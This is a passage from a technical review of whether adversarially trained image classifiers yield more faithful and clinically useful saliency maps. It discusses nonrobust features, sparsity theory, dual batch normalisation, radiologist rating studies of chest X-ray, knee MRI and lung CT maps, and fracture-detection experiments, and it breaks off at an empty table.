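If every pixel carries independent noise of the same strength, A and B are equally accurate on unaltered images, so ordinary training has no reason to choose between them. It would in fact choose neither, because the third model has the same margin with 29% less noise. Under attack, A's loss rises from 0.47 to 0.51 and B's to 0.97. Adversarial training therefore ends up much closer to A, whose gradient map is a single bright dot. (The first-order formula puts B's loss at 0.85, which is somewhat low because the loss curves upwards.)

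The preference for A, the dot, arises only when the limit applies to each pixel separately. If the attacker must instead keep the Euclidean length of δ (the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares) below 0.1, the penalty becomes ε times the Euclidean length of the weights. That length is 1 for both A and B, so both keep a margin of 0.4.

### Patterns that predict the label and that nobody can see

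Tsipras and colleagues worked out a similar case with noise. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and $d$ others each correlate weakly with it. With $d$ = 10,000, a mean shift of 0.03 towards the label and noise with standard deviation 1, the average of the weak features predicts the label correctly more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 in the opposite direction reverses the correlation, so the average is almost always wrong. They prove that in this setting any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. In a slightly narrower version of the problem, adversarial training of a linear classifier gives 95% clean and robust accuracy, because the classifier relies on the one strong feature.

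Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this into a general account. They call any number computed from the image a feature $f(x)$, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With $y=+1$ for one class and $y=-1$ for the other, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

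$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A nonrobust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Model B's pixels are examples because an attacker can change each one from 0.05 to −0.05. Ordinary training favors features only for being useful, so it doesn't exclude nonrobust ones.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such patterns. They gave each photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, a new target class at random. They then perturbed the photograph until a standard network assigned it to that class, and labelled it accordingly. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained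 on the original data and about 10% for guessing. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the figure was 87.9%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help identify the target classes in real photographs.

A perturbation could also carry a little visible cat-like structure, so a second version of the experiment always gives the same class the same wrong label. The visible features of each class are then consistently paired with a wrong label, and a network that learned from them would do worse than chance on ordinary photographs. The network trained this way still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on restricted ImageNet.

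The experiment shows that nonrobust features exist and that standard networks use them, but not that they cause every adversarial perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite a counterexample. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the exceptions "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights. Researchers also disagree about what the features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they should be called features, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many nonrobust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.

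This last disagreement matters to a radiologist because it affects whether a standard network's saliency map highlights the right place. The map may be hard to read but still roughly in the right place if a nonrobust feature responds to one edge of a fracture line, whereas it will highlight somewhere else if the feature responds to grain in the detector. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* confirms that medical images contain nonrobust features, but that alone doesn't establish which kind they are.

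Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on patterns people can't recognise, its explanations can't be both faithful and meaningful to people. The speckle on a standard network's gradient map may be an accurate picture of what the network is sensitive to. If so, smoothing it away makes the map look better but hides some of that sensitivity. On this view, getting a map that is both readable and faithful requires training a different network.

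### Do robust networks respond to visible structure?

Tsipras and colleagues displayed the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks, with no processing except rescaling. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible parts of the object. The researchers then ran PGD with a perturbation limit far larger than the one used in training. This produced a noisy version of the original picture on a standard network, but on a robust network the result often looked like a picture of another class.

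Tsipras and colleagues argue that people ignore small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them too must become more like human vision. The set of permitted perturbations therefore encodes a fact about people, but a rather limited one, because a network that relies on the metal marker also ignores small changes. They describe these experiments as exploratory, and the evidence consists of pictures.

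Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, tried to replace the pictures with a number. They define the alignment between an image and its gradient map as

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{\left|\sum_i x_i\,\partial s/\partial x_i\right|}{\|\nabla s(x)\|_2}$$

If the score is a weighted sum without a constant term, $s(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i$, the numerator of the alignment is the size of the score. Dividing it by the length of the weight vector gives the Euclidean distance from $x$ to the nearest image with a different answer, so alignment equals robustness. The two can differ for a real network, so Etmann and colleagues trained a series of networks with increasingly strong penalties on the squared length of the loss gradient. For each network, they measured the median distance to a successful perturbation on 1,000 images.

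On ImageNet, median alignment rose steadily with median robustness. Within any one network, however, alignment and robustness showed no visible correlation across individual images. An X-ray that is hard to attack therefore need not have a readable saliency map, even if robust networks have more readable maps on average. On handwritten digits, alignment and robustness were correlated across individual images, but alignment stopped rising at high robustness. Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how close each network is to a weighted sum.

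Alignment is also a doubtful substitute for what a clinician wants. It compares the saliency map with the image and depends on how the image is encoded, so inverting the grey scale would change the alignment but not the diagnosis. On an X-ray where black is 0, high saliency on bright bone can raise the alignment a lot, while high saliency on a dark fracture line adds little.

### A theorem about sparse maps

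The two-model example and the first-order expansion don't prove anything about trained neural networks. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues take a step towards a proof about trained networks in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They study two-class problems and networks with one hidden layer, as the numbers of training images and neurons grow without limit and the perturbation budget ε and the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrink to zero. The rates at which ε and weight decay shrink are tied to each other and to the numbers of images and neurons. For instance, ε could be 0.01 with a million images and a million neurons.

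Under these conditions, and some mild ones on the loss and the data, the best networks converge (along a subsequence) to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. If several classifiers tie for the lowest loss, the limit is one that minimises

$$\text{average of }\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\ +\ \alpha\times\text{complexity of }f$$

where $f$ is the score function, α is now the limiting ratio of weight decay to ε, and the complexity measures how large the weights of a network must be to represent $f$. The ℓ1 norm is the one that favoured model A, and statisticians have long used it to obtain solutions with few nonzero entries.

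The theorem describes the limit as ε goes to zero, where accuracy takes priority and robust training uses sparsity only to choose among equally accurate classifiers. In practice, people train with an ε large enough to reduce accuracy, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible network, or very nearly, and it applies to a variant of adversarial training that matches the original method only for special choices of loss. Lunk and colleagues expect the original method to have a penalty of similar form, based on the gradient of the loss, but haven't proved it.

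Their experiments go beyond these assumptions, comparing standard and adversarially trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet. Larger training budgets gave gradients with a smaller ℓ1 norm and more entries near zero, even at budgets that hardly reduced clean accuracy. Counting entries below a fixed threshold is a weak test, because shrinking the whole gradient raises the count but doesn't change the displayed map, which software rescales. Hoyer sparsity is a better measure because it ignores scale. It is 0 if all entries are equally large and 1 if only one is nonzero. For a network with one hidden layer that told frogs from ships, it rose modestly, from 0.12 with standard training to 0.20 with adversarial training and 0.22 with the variant.

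Training with a Euclidean limit on the perturbation didn't raise Hoyer sparsity, and lowered it slightly at larger budgets. This supports the theory, which predicts sparsity only for the per-pixel limit. Sparsity and readability must be at least partly different effects, because Tsipras and colleagues saw readable gradients with both kinds of limit, and Etmann and colleagues used a Euclidean penalty.

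### A sparse map can mark the wrong place

In the example, model A's strong pixel could lie on the fracture or on the metal marker. Adversarial training favours features that give the most signal per pixel, and the bright marker gives a lot.

A hairline fracture may be too faint to withstand a small perturbation. At ε = 4/255, an attacker can brighten the pixels along a dark fracture line by 4 grey levels and darken the bone on either side by 4, which erases any line up to 8 levels darker than its surroundings. On such images the fracture is a nonrobust feature, and adversarial training discourages the network from using it. If the network can use a marker instead, the saliency map could be clean, sparse and faithful but highlight the marker rather than the fracture.

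In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) ran a controlled test of which parts of an image gradient maps highlight. They built each image from two blocks, stacked in random order. One block held a handwritten digit, which determined the class. The other held a square with two diagonals, which was the same in every image and had no bearing on the class. The standard networks' gradient maps highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' maps highlighted only the digit.

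A standard network's saliency map for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. Shah and colleagues call this fault feature leakage. In wrist X-rays, a leaking map might highlight the spot where fractures usually occur, whether or not the patient has one there. An expert who compared such maps with the usual fracture sites could easily be impressed by them.

They also tested ordinary photographs, where nobody knows in advance which pixels matter. They trained one new network on only the pixels that a gradient map ranked highest, and another on only the lowest-ranked pixels. If the map identifies the pixels that matter, the first network should be more accurate. Robust networks' maps passed this test fairly consistently, while standard networks' maps passed on some datasets and failed badly on others.

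This is good evidence that robust training moves saliency towards pixels that predict the label, but those pixels may not show the disease. The marker predicts the label in the training data, so a saliency map that highlighted the marker would easily pass this test. Shah and colleagues had made sure that the digit images contained no such shortcut.

An observation by Lunk and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They computed gradient maps on a photograph of a hummingbird for two wrong classes, "goldfish" and "tennis ball". The robust networks' maps were sparser and more structured than the standard network's for these classes too. This is only one image, but it suggests that a sparse, structured map is not evidence that the class it explains is correct.

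### The rival account: staying close to real images

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains readable maps without appealing to sparsity. Nearly all possible grids of 50,176 pixel values look like static. The grids that look like realistic X-rays form a thin, curved surface called the image manifold. A small change such as slightly widening a fracture keeps an X-ray on this surface, but most small changes, such as adding a grainy pattern that no scanner would produce, move it off.

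One can split the gradient $g$ accordingly into a part along the surface and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ pointing away from it. Add tiny random noise $u$ to the image, with $u_{\text{off}}$ the part of the noise that leaves the surface. Since the score changes by $g\cdot u$, the share of its sensitivity that is off the surface is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(s(x+u_{\text{off}})-s(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(s(x+u)-s(x))^2\big]}\approx\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

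If unrealistic changes to an image have little effect on a network's output, the network's gradient must look like a realistic change, which a person can interpret.

Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training produces such a network because the ordinary loss treats directions differently, even though the robustness penalty treats them all alike. The network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell fractured wrists from healthy ones. Sensitivity off the surface does not improve accuracy on real images, so training can remove it without reducing that accuracy, and removes it first. They acknowledge that they have not proved this.

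This explanation predicts that once training has removed the sensitivity that doesn't help accuracy, further penalties must reduce useful sensitivity, and both accuracy and maps should get worse. To test this, they trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, random noise or adversarial training under a Euclidean limit. They scored each map by its similarity to the change an image generator would make to produce a more typical member of the class. With all three methods, similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level, and then fell as accuracy dropped steeply. The score depends on the quality of the generator, and no person rated the maps. Still, the peak is relevant to choosing ε for a medical network, and the theorem about sparsity doesn't predict it.

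This account also explains why readable gradients appear without adversarial training. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found them under randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its predictions over many noisy copies of the image. Both accounts are probably partly right. Removing off-surface sensitivity would explain why gradients are readable under every kind of robust training, and the per-pixel limit adds sparsity.

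Neither explanation implies that training against perturbations will stop the saliency map from highlighting a metal marker that correlates with fractures. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish the signal, the parts of the image that carry information about the label, from the distractor, which carries none. An ideal classifier's gradient lies entirely on the signal. But under this definition, even a background that correlates with the label is signal, so the marker counts as signal too. Favoring realistic changes to the image doesn't exclude the marker either, because an X-ray with a slightly brighter marker is still realistic.

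### Do readable gradients bring robustness?

If robust training makes gradients readable, it is natural to ask whether it works in reverse. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks to have readable gradients without ever showing them a perturbed image. They added a term to the loss that rewards the gradient for each class for pointing in the same direction as a target $g$:

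$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\lambda\sum_{c}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x s_c(x),\,g(x,c)\big)\Big)$$

Here $s_c$ is the score for class $c$ and λ sets the strength of the reward. The term concerns only the direction of the gradient, so it doesn't directly penalise its size. For the targets they tried several sources. The simplest points from the current image towards one arbitrary training image of class $c$. Another points towards the average of all training images of the class. The most elaborate takes the direction from an image generator. They then attacked 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack:

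| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, Euclidean limit 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Target: one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Target: class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Target: image generator | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, per-pixel limit | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean limit | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |

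So the link runs both ways, at least for photographs. The generator targets gave nearly as much robustness as adversarial training under the Euclidean limit but less under the per-pixel limit, and clean accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Increasing λ made the gradients more readable and the networks more robust. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the generator targets gave 43.5% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 and 74.8% clean accuracy, compared with 28.3% and 54.9% for adversarial training. Many medical datasets are about this small, so this may be the most useful result for a hospital.

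It is less clear that readable gradients themselves make a network robust. Training a network so that its gradient always points towards the same arbitrary photograph of a cat raised robust accuracy from 0 to 46.6% under the Euclidean limit, though such a gradient is little evidence that the network has learned what makes a cat. This kind of target changes slowly from one image to the next, and perhaps any such target would stop a network from developing the many small, erratic sensitivities that an attacker exploits. If so, training a network's gradients to point at a metal marker might also make it more robust.

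## Do clinicians find the saliency maps of robust models more useful?

Most of the saliency maps in the studies above were of everyday photographs, and the researchers either judged the maps themselves or scored them with a formula. Three groups tried the same idea on medical images between 2019 and 2021, but only one asked radiologists for their opinion.

### Boxes on chest X-rays

Khakzar, Albarqouni and Navab (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Features via Adversarially Robust Optimization*, used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for fourteen findings. The collection also includes boxes around the disease in 880 test images, covering eight of the findings. The team trained a network normally until it converged, then continued training with FGSM perturbations on half the images. They set ε at 0.005, or 1.3 grey levels, because the gradient maps looked most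 interpretable at that value.

To score the networks against the boxes, they computed a class activation map for each finding. In this type of network, that is a Grad-CAM map that keeps its negative values. They took the region $M$ where the map exceeded a cut-off and compared it with the box $B$:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area of } M\cap B}{\text{area of } M\cup B}$$

A region that contains the whole box and has twice its area scores 0.5. A map counted as correct if its score passed a threshold, and the team tried several thresholds.

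The robust model located enlarged hearts, pneumonia and infiltration (hazy shadowing) better than the standard model. It was slightly better on four other findings and worse on nodules. Radiologists have little need for a heat map to find an enlarged heart, but help with small nodules would be valuable. Khakzar and colleagues observed that larger training perturbations shifted the gradient map towards the image's most conspicuous feature, which may explain why the robust model was worse at locating nodules.

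The boxes tested only the coarse activation maps. The team's gradient maps changed much more visibly, but they judged these by eye.

### Skin lesions judged by eye

Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, doubted that results from photographs would carry over to medical images, because they suspected that diagnosis depends more on small changes in texture and because medical datasets are usually much smaller. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on 2,400 skin images, 800 each of moles, benign keratoses (harmless growths) and melanomas. They limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation and recommend a limit of 4 for images of the size they used, or about 2.6 grey levels per colour value if the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly.

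The robust model's gradient maps lay mostly inside the lesion, while the standard model's were noisy. On a melanoma, the robust model's Integrated Gradients map highlighted the areas where the colour varied, a common sign of the disease. The team avoided a black baseline because it would have given little attribution to dark features such as melanomas and fracture lines.

No dermatologist rated these maps. The team judged how much of the highlighting fell on the lesion, and showed only correctly classified images. They also published failures, in which robust models' maps highlighted hairs or dark patches at the edge of the image. Retraining with a different random seed changed the maps noticeably.

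The best perturbation limit also varied with the image and the method. Gradient maps were usually clearest with limits between 3 and 5. Occlusion maps were coherent at 4.5 but not at 3.5, and the most informative Grad-CAM map came from a model trained at 1.5. With this many combinations, some maps will look right by chance, and a clinician with a new patient can't try them all and pick the one that fits. The robust models were less accurate than the standard model. Retraining their later layers on unaltered images regained three percentage points of accuracy and made the maps less noisy, but the standard model was still more accurate.

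### Six radiologists and 300 images

The main evidence from clinicians comes from Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*. They trained 50-layer ResNets on three public collections:

- CheXpert, with 191,027 frontal chest X-rays labelled for several diseases
- 3,081 slices from 917 knee MRI scans, labelled by whether the anterior cruciate ligament was intact, partly torn or ruptured
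- 6,691 small patches from 888 lung CT scans, for judging whether a tumour was malignant

For each collection, they compared a standard model with two robust models, both trained against PGD at ε = 0.005. One robust model used dual batch normalisation, which has separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images.

The team then randomly drew 100 images from each collection and computed a gradient map for each model. Six radiologists independently rated how well each map would guide a colleague to the correct diagnosis. A score of 0 meant no correlation between the hot spots and the disease, 3 meant a "definite partial correlation", and 5 meant a clear and unambiguous one. The table gives the mean ratings and standard deviations.

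| Images | Standard | Robust, single normalisation | Robust, dual normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 ± 0.94 | 2.20 ± 1.33 | 2.69 ± 1.56 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 ± 0.74 | 0.74 ± 1.09 | 2.17 ± 1.57 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 ± 0.73 | 2.32 ± 1.72 | 2.50 ± 1.74 |

Adversarial training alone accounted for most of the gain on X-rays and CT, but it hardly helped on knee MRI without dual normalisation. Maps from models with single normalisation often highlighted fluid in the joint, which accompanies many kinds of injury, instead of the ligament.

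Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2020) break the ratings down by reader in a preprint with the same title. All six readers gave the dual-normalisation maps the highest average on all three kinds of image. They also report that all six preferred the single-normalisation maps to the standard ones, but in their table one reader rated the standard knee maps higher (1.65 versus 1.05).

Individual scores varied widely around the averages. One reader's scores for the dual-normalisation CT maps had a mean of 2.67 and a standard deviation of 2.14, not far below the maximum possible of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. That reader must have scored many maps near 0 and many near 5. Maps that are excellent for some patients and useless for others are harder to work with than maps that are always roughly right, because the radiologist has to work out which ones are good.

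All six readers were also co-authors, and one had helped devise the study. The article doesn't mention hiding which model had produced which map, which would have been difficult because the standard maps look like noise. The readers' involvement and any lack of blinding could have inflated the differences, but probably don't explain them entirely, since every reader rated the dual-normalisation maps at least 1.49 points higher than the standard ones on chest X-rays.

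Adversarial training also shows the network many extra versions of each image, so the maps might have improved because the training data were more varied. To check, Han and colleagues trained other networks on X-rays with random pixel noise, and one radiologist rated the maps for 100 X-rays. The mean rating was 1.14 for noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, 1.35 for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 2.14 for adversarial training. The stronger noise was twenty times as large as ε but led to a much lower rating than adversarial training, so the direction of the perturbation matters for the maps as well as for the attack. This fits the gradient penalty derived above, which Han and colleagues also use to explain the sparse maps. It is uncertain whether noise helped at all, because they report no rating of the standard model by this radiologist in the same test.

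### How dual batch normalisation works

Batch normalisation is a common type of layer that keeps the activations in a network within a convenient range. For each feature map, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activations over the current batch of images, and replaces each activation $a$ with

$$\hat a=\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

The network learns the scale γ and the shift β along with its other weights. After training, the layer uses running averages of μ and σ, so one patient's result doesn't depend on who else is in the batch.

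Mixing clean and attacked images can distort these averages. Suppose a feature map has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on clean X-rays, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 on attacked ones. Before scaling and shifting, an activation of 3 normalizes to 2 with the clean statistics, which is an unusually strong response, and to 0 with the attacked statistics, which is average. With equal numbers of both, the combined mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 0.94, so the same activation normalizes to 0.53, which is wrong for both kinds of image.

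Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, measured how much robustness a network loses on ImageNet when clean photographs are added to adversarial training. Under 2,000 steps of PGD at ε = 16/255, a network trained only on attacked photographs had 39.2% accuracy, and one trained on both clean and attacked photographs had 20.9%. Using separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of photograph raised the second figure to 38.3%. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used separate layers to train on attacked photographs as extra data, which raised a large network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 0.7 percentage points.

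Han and colleagues adapted the method to medical images. For each batch of 64, the program does the following:

1. It attacks a copy of every image with ten steps of 0.0025, staying within ε = 0.005.
2. It runs the clean images through the network with the clean normalisation layers and computes the loss.
3. It runs the attacked images through the same convolutional filters with the adversarial normalisation layers and computes the loss again.
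4. It adds the two losses and updates the shared filters and both sets of normalisation layers.

If θ stands for the shared weights, $\gamma_c$ for the clean normalisation layers and $\gamma_a$ for the adversarial ones, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[L_{\theta,\gamma_c}(x_j,y_j)+\max_{\|\delta_j\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L_{\theta,\gamma_a}(x_j+\delta_j,y_j)\Big]$$

The network can run as a clean branch or an adversarial branch, and both use the same filters. The gradient penalty affects the adversarial layers and the shared filters but not the clean layers. Han and colleagues argue that the clean branch therefore keeps fine distinctions that robust training would otherwise smooth away. As evidence, they compared the outputs of the network's layers. In the robust model with single normalisation, the first 35 layers, about 65% of the network, carried nearly the same information,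 as if the network had become shallower. In the dual model, the adversarial branch showed the same pattern, while the clean branch resembled the standard model.

Later work attributes the benefit of dual normalisation more to the separate learned scales and shifts than to the separate averages. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested each component on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*. Under AutoAttack at ε = 16/255, accuracy was 23.1% with full dual normalisation, 23.4% with separate scales and shifts but shared averages, and 10.6% with separate averages but a shared scale and shift. They conclude that the network is learning two tasks, accuracy and robustness, and needs some separate parameters for each.

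### Did the robust models diagnose as well?

Han and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With single normalisation, adversarial training lowered the AUC markedly on the knee and CT datasets and less on the much larger X-ray collection. With dual normalisation, the preprint's tables show hardly any loss on the small datasets and mixed results on X-rays:

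| Task | Standard | Robust, dual normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Lung CT: malignant tumour | 0.952 | 0.955 |
| Knee MRI: intact ligament | 0.824 | 0.825 |
| Knee MRI: partial tear | 0.742 | 0.741 |
| Knee MRI: complete rupture | 0.921 | 0.918 |
| X-ray: enlarged heart | 0.798 | 0.853 |
| X-ray: fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.937 | 0.927 |
| X-ray: consolidation | 0.918 | 0.936 |
| X-ray: pneumonia | 0.857 | 0.794 |
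| X-ray: collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 0.808 | 0.818 |
| X-ray: air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 0.865 | 0.791 |
| X-ray: fluid around the lung (effusion) | 0.912 | 0.931 |

The average over the seven X-ray findings is 0.871 for the standard model and 0.864 for the dual model. Han and colleagues report no significant difference on any task, but their threshold was p < 0.001, and the X-ray test had only 202 images, too few to rule out a real loss of 0.06 on pneumonia or 0.07 on pneumothorax. The knee and CT results may be too high for all the models, because the team split slices and patches at random, apparently without keeping each patient's images together. If slices of the same knee were in both the training and test sets, the network had an easier task than it would with a new patient.

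Han and colleagues attribute the weak pneumonia result to a shortage of cases, since only 2.4% of CheXpert's images are positive for it. But in the preprint they count 20,656 pneumonia images, about 9% of the collection. Most of these were probably images that CheXpert labels "uncertain", which the team treated as positive for every finding except consolidation. Doubtful labels may have contributed to the weak result as much as scarcity did. Consolidation had the fewest positive images of the seven findings, 12,983, yet its AUC rose.

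They also trained the models on 1%, 10% and 100% of the X-rays. For enlarged hearts, oedema and pneumothorax, the model with single normalisation was about as good with 10% of the X-rays as with all of them, while the dual model continued to improve.

The external test used 22,433 X-rays from another institution. The dual model beat the single-normalisation model and came close to the standard one, but was slightly worse than the standard model on enlarged hearts, oedema and atelectasis. It had been 0.055 ahead on enlarged hearts in the original test, so that advantage was either chance or specific to the training hospital. Han and colleagues point to differences in pixel intensity between the two datasets, and to theoretical results showing that robust models need more data to generalise.

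### Which branch did the radiologists see?

A dual network contains two classifiers, and their behaviour can differ greatly. Zhang and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Branch | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.9% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial | 82.8% | 46.2% |

Neither branch of the dual models is both highly accurate and robust. Han and colleagues conclude that these models diagnose as well as standard models, resist attacks and produce useful saliency maps, but they don't state which branch produced the AUCs or the maps. Their published robustness curve seems to come from the adversarially trained model without dual normalisation.

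In the preprint, the AUCs hardly changed when Han and colleagues raised the training ε from 0.005 to 0.04. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, doubling ε to 16/255 left the clean branch at 94% clean accuracy but cut the adversarial branch to 62%. The stable AUCs therefore suggest that Han and colleagues used the clean branch, though the two studies used different data and budgets.

Which branch produced the maps is less clear. If they came from the clean branch, the radiologists preferred the maps of a classifier that probably had little or no robustness, and the study is weak evidence that robustness makes maps useful. If they came from the adversarial branch while the diagnoses came from the clean one, the maps explain a different computation from the one that produced the diagnosis, and a clinician who saw both would have no reason to suspect this. Having radiologists rate the maps of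 both branches, and measuring the robust accuracy of each, would show whether they find the more robust branch's maps more useful.

A hospital would also have to choose a branch in advance because, as Xie and Yuille point out, nobody knows at the time of use whether an image is clean or attacked. Always using the clean branch would leave the classifier open to attack, while always using the adversarial branch would lose the accuracy that dual normalisation was meant to save. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) offers a compromise that needs only one branch after training. During training, the method pulls the network's internal response to an attacked image towards its response to the clean one, but not the reverse. An 18-layer ResNet trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 85.5% clean accuracy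 and 49.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Both figures are better than those of Zhang and colleagues' adversarial branch, but the clean accuracy is still nine points below that of their clean branch.

A follow-up from partly the same team, *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022), found no benefit from dual normalisation. They trained a ResNet to distinguish three types of kidney cancer on tissue slides. On unaltered slides, its AUC was 0.960 with standard training, 0.954 with adversarial training and 0.946 with dual normalisation. The strongest of their three main attacks, at ε = 0.0015, reduced the standard model's AUC to 0.429. The adversarially trained model kept an AUC of 0.932, and dual normalisation did no better than adversarial training. They add that both defences require precise knowledge of the attack,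 which a hospital is unlikely to have.

### What the ratings measured

The best average rating in the study, 2.69, falls between "doubtful" and "definite partial" correlation on the radiologists' scale. With robust models, the maps improved greatly, from nearly useless to partly useful.

The standard model's score of 0.57 was low partly because the radiologists rated only gradient maps, on which standard models do especially badly. Hospitals that use a standard model could choose Grad-CAM instead, and its smooth, coarse maps might have scored much higher. So the ratings don't establish that the best available map of a robust model is better than that of a standard one. Khakzar and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent gain on coarse maps of this type.

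The maps also showed the gradient of the loss, and computing the loss requires the correct label. With a single output this makes little difference, because the label affects only the sign and overall strength of the map. When a network scores several diseases $c$ at once, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}=\sum_c (p_c-y_c)\,\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x_i}$$

This gives most weight to the diseases on which the network was most wrong. Nobody knows $y_c$ for a new patient, so a clinician would need a separate map for each disease. The radiologists didn't rate per-disease maps.

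It is also unclear what counts as a good map of a healthy knee. About three quarters of the knee scans show an intact ligament. In a sample with the same proportion, the mean score could not exceed about 1.25 if every healthy knee scored 0, but the dual-normalisation maps averaged 2.17. Either the sample contained mostly injured knees, or the readers also gave credit for marking an intact ligament.

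The scale measures clinical alignment but is a poor measure of faithfulness. In the metal-marker example, the faithful map of the marker would score 0 and the unfaithful map of the crack would score 5. The preprint warns of classifiers that rely on a hospital department's tag in the X-ray, a kind of error these ratings would not reveal.

The readers also did not make any diagnoses with the maps. A radiologist may find a map sensible but diagnose no more accurately with it, or may trust the classifier's wrong answer more because the map looks plausible. Han and colleagues say the effect of the maps on diagnostic accuracy is an open question. Answering it would take a trial in which radiologists read the same kinds of images with and without the maps, including images the classifier gets wrong.

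A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026, and of medical journals from 2022 on, found no study that repeats the comparison with other clinicians, though it could have missed one. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues had a doctor judge only whether the adversarial noise was visible. Najafi and colleagues compared maps with fractures that surgeons had marked, so their scores don't depend on how convincing a map looks to a rater.

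## What do the experiments on fracture detection show?

In an April 2025 study, Najafi and colleagues directly tested whether robust fracture classifiers have better saliency maps. They counted how many of the surgeons' marks each map covered.

### Networks trained on photographs, applied to X-rays

The team took six networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks ranked by robust accuracy. All six were trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, five with robust training and one without. The team replaced each network's last layer and trained only the new layer to distinguish fractured bones from healthy ones. The X-rays came from a public collection of 10,580 images from all regions of the body, with 506 set aside for testing.

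Freezing the layers affects what the experiment can show. If $h_1,\dots,h_K$ are the outputs of the frozen layers, the score and its gradient are

$$s(x)=b+\sum_k w_k h_k(x),\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}=\sum_k w_k\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_i}$$

The X-rays determine only $b$ and the weights $w_k$, so the gradient map is a weighted mixture of sensitivities that the network learned from photographs of dogs, cars and furniture. Han and colleagues did their adversarial training on medical images, whereas Najafi and colleagues tested whether features from robust photograph classifiers suit X-rays. That is a different question, but a practical one, because a hospital could download such a network and avoid the expense of adversarial training.

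There is a reason to expect robustness to carry over. A perturbation can change the score by at most

$$|s(x+\delta)-s(x)|\le \|w\|_2\,\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|_2$$

Robust training on photographs keeps the second factor small for photographs, but not necessarily for X-rays, so the team measured it. They attacked all six networks with ten-step PGD at ε = 4/255. For each measure, the table compares the standard model with the best result among the five robust models, so the best results may come from different models.

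| Measure | Standard model | Best robust result |
|---|---|---|
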